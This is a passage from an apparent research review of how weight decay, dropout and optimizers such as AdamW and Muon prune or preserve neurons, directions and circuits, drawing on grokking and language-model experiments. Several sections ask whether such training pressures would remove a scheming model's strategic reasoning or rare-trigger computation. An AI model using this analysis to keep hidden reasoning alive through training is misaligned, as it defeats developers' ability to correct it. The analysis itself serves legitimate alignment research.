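An experiment by Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with this. With P = 53, their networks never generalized at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. They suspect that stronger decay was needed to favour the general circuit, since memorizing so few pairs requires only a small weight norm. If Varma and colleagues are right, the runs at λ = 1 may have been too short.

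Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs and found at least 6 clear cases of semi-grokking, in which accuracy on unseen pairs rose late in training but only to a middling level. Many other runs stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. In one, accuracy reached about 55 percent after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100 percent. Varma and colleagues think the circuits were about equally efficient until training produced a more efficient general one. When two circuits are almost equally efficient, weight decay may take a very long time to shift the network toward one of them.

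The starting point also mattered. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70 percent accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that already had the general circuit kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. An established circuit can evidently persist on less data than it takes to form one.

In a run that Varma and colleagues examined closely, the scores from both circuits grew between epochs 200 and 1,500 while the total weight norm fell. They suggest that training may have been removing irrelevant weights. If so, decay was removing weights that belonged to neither circuit well before the general circuit took over.

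### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that grokking also happens without weight decay. They consider the explanation incomplete rather than wrong, because gradient descent may itself tend towards efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. The speed of grokking would then depend on the sum of the two effects, which would explain why grokking slows as λ falls but does not always disappear when λ is zero.

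*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation for why networks without decay often fail to generalize. After such a network has fitted its data, most of its gradient makes all the scores larger, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. The loss compares the exponential of the right answer's score with the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Eventually the right answer's exponential is so large that rounding removes the others from the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the part of the gradient that strengthens right answers vanishes, and the network stops improving.

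Prieto and colleagues tested this by changing the precision of the arithmetic. On datasets of intermediate size, networks without weight decay started to generalize and then stopped when the rounding errors set in, which happened later at higher precision. They then replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. With this change, a small network trained on 40 percent of the pairs learned modular addition without any regularizer, although it had stayed at chance with the ordinary loss. The norm of its weights rose substantially while it generalized.

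In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each gradient that pointed along the existing weights, so that the network could not lower its loss just by scaling them up. The network then generalized without the usual delay. They conclude that the main roles of weight decay in grokking are to prevent this scaling and the resulting rounding errors.

Rounding errors may have stopped learning in the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay (λ = 0). This weakens the inference that those networks failed to generalize because they lacked a pressure towards efficient circuits. But rounding errors don't explain ungrokking, in which a network with perfect training accuracy switches from one working solution to another. The efficiency account predicted ungrokking before it was observed.

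Several other results show that grokking does not require a falling weight norm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that student networks, which learn from another network's outputs, grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weight norm rose steadily. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites similar findings by Golechha on handwritten digits and film reviews. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that a simple model can grok without weight decay, and that regularization can prevent it from reaching a given test performance.

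However, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width all generalized at about the same weight norm, as expected if the norm had to fall to a threshold. A common threshold under weight decay does not rule out grokking at other norms without it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. In its experiments, raising the effective learning rate triggered grokking at arbitrary points in training, and weight decay raises that rate by shrinking the weights.

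Evidence that networks can grok without weight decay does not rule out weight decay as the main cause of cleanup, the removal of the memorized solution. High accuracy on unseen data means that the general circuit dominates the output, which can happen while the memorized solution remains if the general circuit has outgrown it.

Weight decay does not always favour the solution that generalizes. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) studied a problem whose true solution has mostly zero weights. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, the quantity that weight decay penalizes, only memorized the data because it spread small values over many weights. In modular addition, by contrast, the general circuit happens to have a small sum of squared weights.

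### The amount of decay required

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, measured how the outcome of training depends on the weight decay coefficient λ. (Verma is not the Varma of the efficiency account.) The main experiments were 210 runs of a small four-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, with AdamW and a learning rate of 0.001. Below a threshold of about λ = 0.016, the networks mostly just memorized. From λ = 0.1 to 2, nearly all of them generalized, and the time this took fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as λ increased. At λ = 10, the attention heads all collapsed into the same pattern, and the network failed.

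The threshold depends on the setup. It was about 0.05 for a network without attention, and about 0.008 when Verma pooled four arithmetic tasks and trained for 10,000 epochs. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found a boundary near λ = 1, more than 60 times Verma's main estimate, across 384 configurations of another small network. Any such threshold also depends partly on when training stops, because networks with weaker decay take longer to generalize.

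Kataria also estimated that doubling λ shortens the time to generalize by about 36 percent, and that doubling the amount of data shortens it by about 75 percent. The effect of data fits the efficiency account, in which memorizing more data requires larger weights. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks that learned two tasks at once never generalized at λ = 0, generalized slowly at 0.1, and were at least twice as fast at 0.2 to 0.3.

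Weight decay seems to matter less once the general circuit is in place. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that, in a network that had already generalized on a bracket-matching task, switching off decay during further training lowered accuracy by only 0.009. Over longer periods the results are mixed. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without decay generalized but later stopped doing so, while the same network with λ = 0.01 kept generalizing. Verma also saw late losses of generalization with decay: after 20,000 epochs, all five runs at λ = 0.1 still generalized, but only three of five at λ = 1 did. These samples are small, but they give little reason to expect that stronger decay makes a general solution more secure.

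### Replaced circuits and added circuits

The memorizing circuit helped the network fit its training data, and it faded because another circuit came to do the same with smaller weights. A schemer's extra reasoning may have no such replacement, so whether cleanup is a good analogy for the removal of scheming depends on what that reasoning contributes to the model's training performance.

If a computation contributes nothing, weight decay can remove it without a replacement. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Muşat (2025) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. A network with two weights computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from weights of −1 and 1, it quickly fits the example with weights close to 0 and 2. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights to 1 and 1, and the network can add any two numbers.

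The intermediate weights (0, 2) are the sum of (1, 1), which adds correctly, and (−1, 1), which computes x₂ − x₁. This second part outputs zero on the training example, but for the input 3 + 1 it outputs −2, so the network outputs 2 instead of 4. Weight decay removes the second part because no training output depends on it.

Muşat proves that when networks are trained with squared error, in the limit of a very small weight decay coefficient λ and learning rate, training after memorization reduces the weight norm as directly as it can while keeping the loss almost at zero. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, so it does not cover AdamW.

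Sager and colleagues found evidence for the same process in modular addition. They compared learning rules, including several that do not follow the gradient of the loss, and measured how much weight remained in directions that leave the training outputs unchanged. Across nine configurations with three runs each, the amounts in networks that generalized did not overlap with the amounts in those that did not. Some of the learning rules kept adding weight in these directions, so decay could not clear it. Weight decay therefore removes unused weights only if nothing else in training sustains them.

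A schemer's reasoning would be harder to remove if its good performance in training depended on that reasoning, because the task gradient would then maintain the weights involved. Weight decay could favour a way of producing the same behaviour with smaller weights, such as a direct tendency to do the task, but training would first have to build it. In modular addition, the circuit with smaller weights formed alongside the memorized one, but this is not guaranteed for other pairs of solutions.

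Removing strategic reasoning may also reduce the weight penalty much less than removing a memorizing circuit does. The penalty on a memorizing circuit grows with every training example, so the general circuit has a big advantage on a large enough dataset. Strategic reasoning has no obvious need for more weights as the data grow. If a model with that reasoning has only a slightly higher penalty than one without it, the semi-grokking runs, where the circuits were evenly matched, may be a closer comparison than ordinary grokking.

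### From modular addition to language models

Experiments on modular addition offer unusually strong causal evidence because researchers know the general algorithm and how to measure it, and can vary the decay coefficient while holding everything else fixed. These conditions are very different from those of language model pretraining.

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same few thousand examples about 14,000 times before cleanup ended. To see whether this repetition mattered, they also trained a network on five-digit addition with new random examples at every step. Its training and test losses fell together, and there was no memorized solution to clean up. When they used only 700 training examples, the network showed grokking. A language model that sees most of its text once is closer to the network trained on new examples, although it may still memorize passages that appear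 many times.

Decay was also strong. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, an idle weight shrinks by a thousandth per step, about 33 times as much as with the illustrative language model settings used earlier.

Modular addition has two separate groups of solutions, one quick to learn but inefficient and the other slow to learn but efficient. Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sudden change relies on there being no solutions in between. They expect language models to contain many kinds of circuits for different abilities, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. Efficiency is also harder to define in language models, because no single circuit gets every training answer right.

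Varma and colleagues point to one result beyond arithmetic that may fit their account. Singh and colleagues found that transformers trained without weight decay gradually stopped learning from examples in their input and relied on information stored in their weights instead. With weight decay, this ability to learn from the input remained strong. Varma and colleagues suggest that it is the more efficient general solution, but they did not measure its efficiency.

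## Experiments on which neurons and directions fall out of use

After cleanup removes one solution to a task, the solution that remains may use only some of the network's neurons. Sager and colleagues investigated what determines how many it uses. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31, using Adam with coupled weight decay, and compared the first-layer neurons by the size of their outgoing weights.

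### How many neurons a circuit uses

If a_j is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights and the layer has n neurons, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σ a_j)² / (n · Σ a_j²)

The participation ratio equals 1 if all n neurons have outgoing weights of the same size, and 1/n if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. Multiplying it by n gives an effective number of neurons. For example, four neurons with outgoing weights of size 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a participation ratio of ½ and an effective count of 2.

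The trained networks had an effective count of about 154 neurons out of 256. About 84 neurons were nearly unused (below a tenth of the layer's average). Wider networks used more neurons but a smaller share of them. The effective count was 30 in a layer of 32 and 332 in a layer of 2,048.

When the networks had just fitted their training data, at around epoch 100, all the neurons took part, and the participation ratio was 0.997. The ratio fell to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time the networks generalized, roughly 1,200 to 1,400 epochs later, and changed little after that. Neurons therefore fell out of use while the general circuit was forming, not in a separate phase afterwards.

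### The gradient relative to the decay

Adam with coupled decay shrinks weights fastest when their task gradients are small. The task gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights. When the outgoing weights shrink, this gradient shrinks too, so the incoming weights decay faster.

To test this account, Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights to the layer's average length, without changing its direction, before passing it to Adam. The effective count rose from about 154 to 254, and no neuron was nearly unused. Training loss stayed within a few percent of its previous value, but test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

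The networks still used the same algorithm. With or without the intervention, a trigonometric function fitted to the network's scores alone classified every unseen pair correctly. The neurons' effects on the output also became more even. When the researchers deleted neurons one at a time, the participation ratio of the resulting changes in output was 0.42 for the ordinary networks and 0.80 for the equalized ones.

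Equalizing the gradients changes each neuron's gradient relative to both its neighbours' gradients and its own decay. In one control, Sager and colleagues left the gradients alone and rescaled only the decay, so that each neuron had the same ratio of gradient to decay as under equalization. The participation ratio was again 0.993. In a second control, they equalized the gradients but rescaled the decay by the same factors, which kept each neuron's original ratio. The participation ratio fell to 0.574, and about 92 neurons were nearly unused. A neuron therefore stays in use when its gradient is large relative to the rest of its update, which here is the decay.

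This part of the update is not always weight decay on the neuron's own weights. In a transformer with an unusually wide feedforward layer, trained with AdamW, the gradients eventually shrank until the constant ε dominated the denominator of the update. Rescaling ε for each neuron raised the participation ratio from 0.61 to 0.98. But the gradients' size relative to ε explains only part of this case, because equalizing the gradients still had about half its effect when their ratio to ε stayed fixed. The problem arose only when AdamW decayed the parameters of the normalization layers. In networks with layer normalization and coupled decay, decaying each neuron's adjustable gain left about 164 of 256 neurons nearly unused.

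Another control suggests that the task could have used the neurons that fell out of use. At each step, the researchers kept the same set of gradient sizes but assigned them to neurons at random. The participation ratio rose to 0.992, so a neuron falls out of use only if its gradient stays small for a long time. Coupled decay removed neurons whose contribution to a shared computation stayed small. With balanced decay, the same layer ran the same algorithm on nearly all its neurons.

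Neurons also came back into use much faster than they fell out of it. When Sager and colleagues switched on equalization in a network that had already generalized, the participation ratio passed 0.95 within 300 epochs. When they switched it off in an equalized network, the ratio had fallen only to about 0.7 after 30,000 epochs and was still falling.

### A small language model

Sager and colleagues then trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 393 million tokens (words or word fragments) of simple stories. They measured the outgoing weights of the neurons in its feedforward blocks.

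| Training method | Units nearly unused | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with coupled decay | 23.9% | 1.378 |
| Coupled decay, gradients equalized, ratio to decay unchanged | 30.7% | 1.388 |
| Coupled decay, balanced for each unit | 1.3% | 1.367 |
| AdamW, λ = 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.330 |

To balance the decay, they scaled each unit's decay in proportion to the size of its gradient, keeping the average decay the same. This reduced the number of nearly unused units by 95 percent, so their number depended on how the decay was distributed, not just on its overall strength. With ordinary coupled decay, most of the nearly unused units were in the first two of the six blocks, where they made up about half of all units.

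Developers usually train large language models with decoupled decay, so the AdamW result is the most relevant to them. It fits the theory, in which AdamW keeps units whose gradients are weak but consistent.

The AdamW runs may have been too short to show units falling out of use slowly. If they used the same learning rates as the other runs, a unit that never received a gradient would have shrunk to about a tenth of its starting size. A unit whose gradient vanished halfway through would have kept about two thirds of its size and still counted as in use. Decoupled decay has more time to shrink such units in pretraining runs with more steps.

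A regularizer can target the units' activity directly. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) added an L1 penalty proportional to the absolute size of the feedforward activations. At the recommended strength, more than 30 percent of the neurons were inactive for an entire training step of about a million tokens. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.9 percent under AdamW, which counts neurons with small weights rather than inactive ones.

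### Unused neurons as spare capacity

Deleting nearly unused neurons barely reduces performance on the original task. On modular addition, Sager and colleagues deleted neurons in order of outgoing weight size, smallest first. Networks trained with ordinary coupled decay kept at least 90 percent test accuracy until 62 percent of their neurons were gone, while the equalized networks did so only until 20 percent were gone. Tan, Sia and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature*, trained image classifiers with decay coefficients of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. Deleting the smallest weights did much less damage to the networks trained with stronger decay.

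The nearly unused neurons helped the networks learn a new task. Sager and colleagues took networks that had learned addition and trained them on subtraction, which needs the same angles but combines them differently. The ordinary networks reached 90 percent accuracy after about 640 epochs, while the equalized networks took 1,540 and new networks took 1,410. In a separate experiment, deleting the nearly unused neurons before training on subtraction raised the time from 652 to 1,204 epochs but did not change accuracy on addition. These neurons accounted for about two thirds of the ordinary networks' advantage over the equalized ones.

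The advantage disappeared when the new task needed only a different readout of the same sums, such as adding 7 to every answer. All the networks that had learned addition were slower than new networks to learn multiplication, which needs different features.

The deletion experiment doesn't show why the unused neurons helped, because it set both their incoming and outgoing weights to zero and kept them there during later training. The neurons may still have detected something useful for subtraction, or they may just have provided room for new features. In either case, neurons that weight decay has made nearly irrelevant to one task can quickly become important again.

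Han and colleagues found a related effect in language models, where stronger weight decay during pretraining led to better performance after fine-tuning on new tasks. But they used AdamW, which left few nearly unused units in the small language model above, so spare neurons may not explain the improvement.

### Neuron death under Muon

Neurons can also fall out of use because of how an optimizer scales the gradient. Muon, which developers increasingly use for large language models, keeps a running average of the gradient of each whole weight matrix. It then updates the weights using a matrix that has the same singular directions as this average but gives them all equal strength.

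Each row of a feedforward block's first matrices contains the incoming weights of one neuron. These matrices have more rows than columns, so Muon can update some rows much more than others. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) proved that a row with small enough gradients also receives a small update, provided the gradients are not too weak in any singular direction. A neuron with small updates learns little, so its gradients can stay small. AdamW avoids this by rescaling each weight's gradient separately.

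Dewulf and colleagues found two distinct groups of neurons in their language models trained with Muon. One group had updates of about average size, and the other, which they call dead, had updates close to zero. Giving every row an update of equal length eliminated the dead neurons and lowered validation loss in a 340-million-parameter model. This change affected only the part of the update that comes from the gradient, so weight decay was not the main cause, although it would presumably shrink a neuron further once its updates became small.

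They also examined two published models trained with Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if it would receive less than 1 percent of the average squared update and its activations were below 5 percent of its layer's median. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of the 524,288 feedforward neurons were dead, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28 percent of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead. As the theory predicts, dead neurons were not a problem in its later layers, which consist of many small expert networks whose matrices have more columns than rows.

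About 99.8 percent of the dead neurons in Rnj-1 were dead on all four test datasets, which covered web text, code and mathematics. Dewulf and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons contribute little to any input, but describe their analysis of published models as preliminary. A neuron that responds only to a rare trigger would also appear dead if the trigger was missing from all four datasets. Even if all these neurons are idle, Muon's small updates help explain why they learn little but do not show that training removed a computation they once carried out.

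### Directions instead of neurons

Weight decay can also simplify a layer without removing any neuron. If one of a weight matrix's singular values falls to zero, the matrix no longer transmits the corresponding input direction, but every neuron may still have large weights.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) studies this effect in attention layers, where two weight matrices often act only through their product. The query and key matrices form one such pair, and another pair determines what a head passes on. The paper proves that an L2 penalty on both matrices in a pair has the same local minima as a penalty on the product's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), as long as the product's rank stays within the limit set by the size of the two matrices.

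A single direction is enough to show why this matters. Suppose that a value s would fit the data best, and that the network produces x = a·b. For a given x, the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) is smallest when a and b have the same size, and it then equals λx. The network therefore minimizes

½(s − x)² + λx

The minimum is at x = s − λ if s is larger than λ, and at zero otherwise. A single weight w with the ordinary penalty (λ/2)w² ends at s/(1 + λ), which is smaller than s but never zero. With λ = 0.4 and two directions of strength 1 and 0.3, the product keeps strengths of 0.6 and 0, while a single matrix keeps about 0.71 and 0.21. The product loses the weaker direction, which would have helped a little, because its strength is below λ.

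Under gradient descent with very small steps, the two penalties become equal exponentially fast, well before training ends. AdamW doesn't minimize this penalized loss, so Kobayashi and colleagues also used it to train language models with 125 million parameters. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to make up 95 percent of their sum. The rank of both attention products fell as they increased the decay on the attention layers, and it was already noticeably lower at λ = 0.1 than with no decay.

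The lost directions seem to have contributed little. With λ fixed at 0.1 in the feedforward blocks, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.72 without decay on the attention layers, 11.67 with λ = 0.1 there and 11.70 with λ = 0.25. These differences are barely larger than the measurement uncertainty. In the published weights of Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, the paired matrices had nearly matching sizes, as expected if the nuclear norm penalty is active. But there was no version trained without decay for comparison.

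The effect may be weaker at standard settings than these results suggest. Han and colleagues found that the default of λ = 0.1 left the query-key products of their language models close to full rank, while λ = 1 roughly halved their rank. Differences in model size, training length or the measure of rank could explain the disagreement. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also found that stronger decay lowered rank further across several kinds of task, until it was so strong that the weights collapsed. In a small transformer that Xu and colleagues trained with λ = 0.8, the rows of the query and key matrices lined up with one another, which also reduces the number of distinct directions.

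For a single matrix, standard weight decay has no built-in preference for removing weak directions, because each decay step multiplies all the singular values by the same factor. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) point this out in *Spectral Weight Decay*, and replace that step with one that subtracts approximately the same amount from each singular value, which shrinks small values proportionally more. In a model with 257 million parameters, this roughly halved the average effective rank compared with no decay, but validation loss was 1.1 percent higher.

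The same researchers tested how far they could compress language models with 500 million parameters by discarding weak directions. When they allowed validation loss to rise by 4 percent, they could compress models trained with their method by a factor of 1.89, but models trained with standard decay by a factor of only 1.14. Standard decay had apparently left most weight matrices with few directions that the model could do without. When they applied their method only after pretraining, it needed a much larger coefficient to lower the rank appreciably, and the loss at the same rank was higher than when they used the method throughout training. Directions seem harder to remove once a model uses them.

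### Computation spread across neurons in use

The sizes of neurons' outgoing weights do not show how many neurons a task needs. Sager and colleagues trained another modular addition network with AdamW. Its participation ratio was 0.93, so by outgoing weights it seemed to use nearly every neuron. They then repeatedly removed the neuron whose removal did the least harm on the training data. On average, 77 of the 256 neurons were enough for 95 percent test accuracy, compared with 70 in networks trained with coupled decay. AdamW had therefore preserved much more redundancy than the count of nearly unused neurons suggests.

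Unused computation may also share neurons with useful computation. Suppose an unused circuit accounts for 1 percent of the squared outgoing weights of every neuron in a layer. Removing it would shrink the norm of each neuron's outgoing weights by only about 0.5 percent and leave the participation ratio unchanged. The useful computation would keep every neuron above the threshold whether or not decay had removed the unused circuit. Strategic reasoning in a language model could plausibly be spread across neurons like this, and if it is, counting unused neurons would not show whether decay had removed it.

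Singular values can reveal a computation spread over many neurons, but only if its directions are separate from those the task uses. Sager and colleagues compared memorizing and generalizing networks using a more direct measure, the amount of weight in directions that leave every training output unchanged. This measure doesn't depend on which neurons contain the weights. They reported it for modular addition, where the complete training set has fewer than 600 examples, but not for their language model.

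## Dropout and other noise: experiments on redundancy

Dropout adds noise to a network's computation during training, and the network can reduce the harm by relying less on any single neuron. In the modular addition networks, coupled weight decay left many neurons nearly unused, whereas dropout brought almost all of them into use.

### How dropout works

Dropout switches off a new random set of neurons for each training example. The network computes its answer with the neurons that remain, and the gradient passes only through them. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible thinned versions, which all share the same weights. After training, the network uses all its neurons. To keep the average signal the same, a common version of dropout multiplies the surviving outputs by 1/(1 − p) during training, where p is the probability of dropping a neuron.

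### The penalty in a linear model

Suppose a model's output is Σ wᵢxᵢ and dropout acts on the inputs xᵢ. It multiplies each input by a random factor that is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. This factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of

(1 − p) · 1/(1 − p)² − 1 = p/(1 − p)

With a squared-error loss, the noise adds its variance to the average loss. The factors are independent, so their contributions add up to a penalty of

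p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ² E[xᵢ²]

where E[xᵢ²] is the average squared value of the input over the training data. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, derived this penalty for linear regression. (Their p is the probability of keeping an input, so their version has (1 − p)/p.) Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived an approximate version for a wider class of models.

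Suppose, for example, that the input and the correct output are both 1, and p = ½. With a single weight of 1, the output is 0 or 2, so the squared error is always 1. If the weight is split into two copies of ½, each with its own copy of the input, the output is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half of the time and 2 a quarter of the time, so the average squared error is ½. Splitting the weight in two halves the penalty, and splitting it into n equal copies would divide the penalty by n.

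Weight decay also favours the split in this example, but it neither favours nor penalises splitting a two-layer circuit into exact copies. The noise from dropout on a hidden neuron depends on how much the neuron contributes to the output, not on how that contribution is divided between its incoming and outgoing weights. Two half-strength copies therefore cause half as much noise as one neuron, even when the weight decay penalty is the same for both.

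Exact copies are still an inefficient defence when the number of neurons is limited. Srivastava and colleagues compare them to repeating every symbol of a message sent over a noisy line, which uses more capacity than a good error-correcting code, and they expect the neurons in a layer to keep learning different things. The linear penalty also leaves out part of what dropout does. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) found a second regularizing effect from the randomness of the updates, much like the effect of training on small batches.

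### Inputs that are rarely or never active

If an input is always zero in training, its weight adds nothing to the dropout penalty. By contrast, Wager and colleagues show that adding random noise of variance σ² to every input of a linear model is equivalent to an L2 penalty proportional to σ²Σwᵢ². This penalty applies to such a weight too, because the added noise passes through it to the output. So, at least in a linear model, added noise can shrink a dormant computation that dropout would leave alone.

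Dropout can also put only a small penalty on computation that is useful but rare. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability q of one of two answers, the approximate penalty contains an extra factor of q(1 − q) for each example. This factor is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and about 0.01 when q is 0.01 or 0.99. A feature can therefore have a large weight and add little to the penalty if q is close to 0 or 1 whenever the feature is active.

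Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 informative features, each active 4 percent of the time, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. On test examples with at least some active informative features, accuracy was 73 percent with dropout and 66 percent with an L2 penalty, with both methods tuned. Dropout thus avoids some of the risk that weight decay poses to rare skills, but it does so by penalizing anything rarely active more lightly, whether or not it is useful.

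### Deleting neurons and layers

Sager and colleagues included dropout as a control in their modular addition experiments. Their reference networks had a participation ratio of about 0.60. Dropout raised it to 0.95 at a rate of 0.1 and to 0.99 at a rate of 0.5, so nearly all the neurons had outgoing weights of similar size.

They also deleted random neurons from the trained networks and averaged test accuracy over deletion rates from 0 to 80 percent. The average was 0.67 for the reference networks, 0.79 with dropout at 0.1 and 0.82 with dropout at 0.5. Networks with equalized gradients reached 0.77, although no neurons were dropped during their training. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from spreading the computation evenly across neurons rather than from training with neurons missing.

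Dropout also worked against the shrinking effect of weight decay. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the total weight norm was 30.2. It was 26.6 in the equalized networks, whose norm stayed close to that of the reference.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to whole layers in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*. They trained residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a signal that also bypasses the block. For every batch, stochastic depth skips a random set of blocks. The probability that a block stays active falls steadily from nearly 1 at the first block to 0.5 at the last. In a network with 54 blocks, about 40 were active at a time. After training, every block runs, and its output is multiplied by the probability that it was active during training.

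The method was designed to make very deep networks easier to train. It lowered the error on CIFAR-10, a small image classification benchmark, from 6.41 to 5.25 percent, but did not help on the much larger ImageNet dataset. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that networks trained this way are also more robust to having some of their layers skipped after deployment.

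In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) aimed for this side effect with a method called LayerDrop. They dropped each transformer layer with probability 0.2 during training so that they could later remove layers permanently. Their 16-layer language model had a test perplexity of 18.3, against 18.7 for the same architecture without LayerDrop. When they removed every other layer, validation perplexity was 20.78, and further training improved it only to 20.56, so the eight remaining layers evidently needed little adjustment to work without the others.

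Models trained with LayerDrop and then shortened did better than models of the same depth trained from scratch, while models trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after losing layers. Even with LayerDrop, the first and last layers mattered most, and removing consecutive layers did much more damage than removing every other layer.

### Redundancy without dropout

Language models can compensate for a missing layer even if no layer or neuron was ever dropped in training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, trained without dropout or stochastic depth. They gave it 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport a named person plays. On each prompt, they disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with its outputs on other prompts. They measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the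 score of the model's original top answer.

They found two kinds of compensation. In one example of the first kind, disabling the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The second kind occurred in some late feedforward blocks that normally lower the score of the top answer. These blocks lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

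Only the first response is a backup in the ordinary sense. In the second, a component that normally counteracts another's output does so less, and this response became more important with depth. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where it accounted for 92 percent of the variance and came almost entirely from the feedforward blocks. The figure of 70 percent therefore overstates how much of the model's computation is duplicated.

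Earlier researchers had found similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout caused it, but the results of McGrath and colleagues show that dropout is not necessary. They find the effect puzzling because it protects the model against a failure that never happens in use, and so looks like a waste of parameters. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favour backups in the same way as dropout. The surviving backups may also be useful on other prompts, in which case they are not unused computation.

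### Circuits that need many parts at once

Dropout may also weaken some circuits instead of protecting them. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with an analogy in which ten conspiracies of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one that needs all fifty people to play their parts. If each person is absent with probability 0.1, all fifty are present 0.5 percent of the time, while at least one of the ten small conspiracies is complete 99.99 percent of the time.

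The linear calculation extends to this case. Suppose a circuit supplies an output of 1 but fails completely if any of its d neurons is missing. Its dropout penalty is then

(1 − p)^(−d) − 1

At p = 0.1, the penalty is 0.11 for a circuit that needs one neuron and 1.87 for one that needs ten. Adding a second copy of the ten-neuron circuit, with each copy at half strength, halves the penalty. Replacing the circuit with one that needs only five neurons cuts the penalty by 63 percent, with fewer neurons. Dropout therefore favors simpler circuits as well as backups. LayerDrop applies the same pressure to depth. At a rate of 0.2, a computation that needs ten particular layers is intact in only 11 percent of training steps.

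Some direct evidence indicates that dropout breaks up dependence between neurons. Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks to reproduce images of handwritten digits, one with a dropout rate of 0.5 and one without dropout. Both reproduced new images about equally well. In the network without dropout, single neurons did not seem to detect anything recognizable, and the network relied on their combined effect, whereas many neurons in the dropout network detected edges, strokes or spots. The neurons in the dropout network were also less active, with an average output of about 0.7 instead of 2.0. Dropout can thus make each neuron more self-contained, with fewer neurons strongly active on a given input.

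Weaker evidence comes from language models in which adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the second layer was responding to the first.

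Relying on two layers to work together in this way is risky if either may be missing. This pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, whose architectures include dropout, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be the reason. But the model families differ in many other ways, and nobody has trained the same model with and without dropout to check.

The cancellation also grew during pretraining despite weight decay. In one model it was absent after 5 percent of training, visible after 21 percent and stronger by the end. The researchers think this apparently wasted computation could be useful, because one layer may add several interpretations of a word and the next may remove those that don't fit the context.

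The argument that dropout weakens fragile circuits applies only if the circuit runs during training and its failures raise the loss. Even then, a circuit with many parts can survive if the network spreads each part over enough neurons. For example, Nanda and colleagues' networks learned the general solution to modular addition with a dropout rate of 0.5.

If a model performs well in training by relying on a long chain of strategic steps, dropout favours any simpler way to produce the same behaviour. However, dropout could also strengthen the chain by rewarding backups for its steps.

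### Dropout in current language models

Dropout seems to have largely disappeared from language model pretraining. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, write that large language models do not use it because a single pass over the data causes little overfitting. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a rate of 0.1, while the developers of LLaMA reported no dropout setting. A missing setting is weaker evidence than an explicit zero, but limited overfitting is also a good reason to leave dropout out.

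Liu and colleagues pretrained a BERT model and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at various dropout rates. The models without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35 percent of training was also worse than using none. In the largest model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

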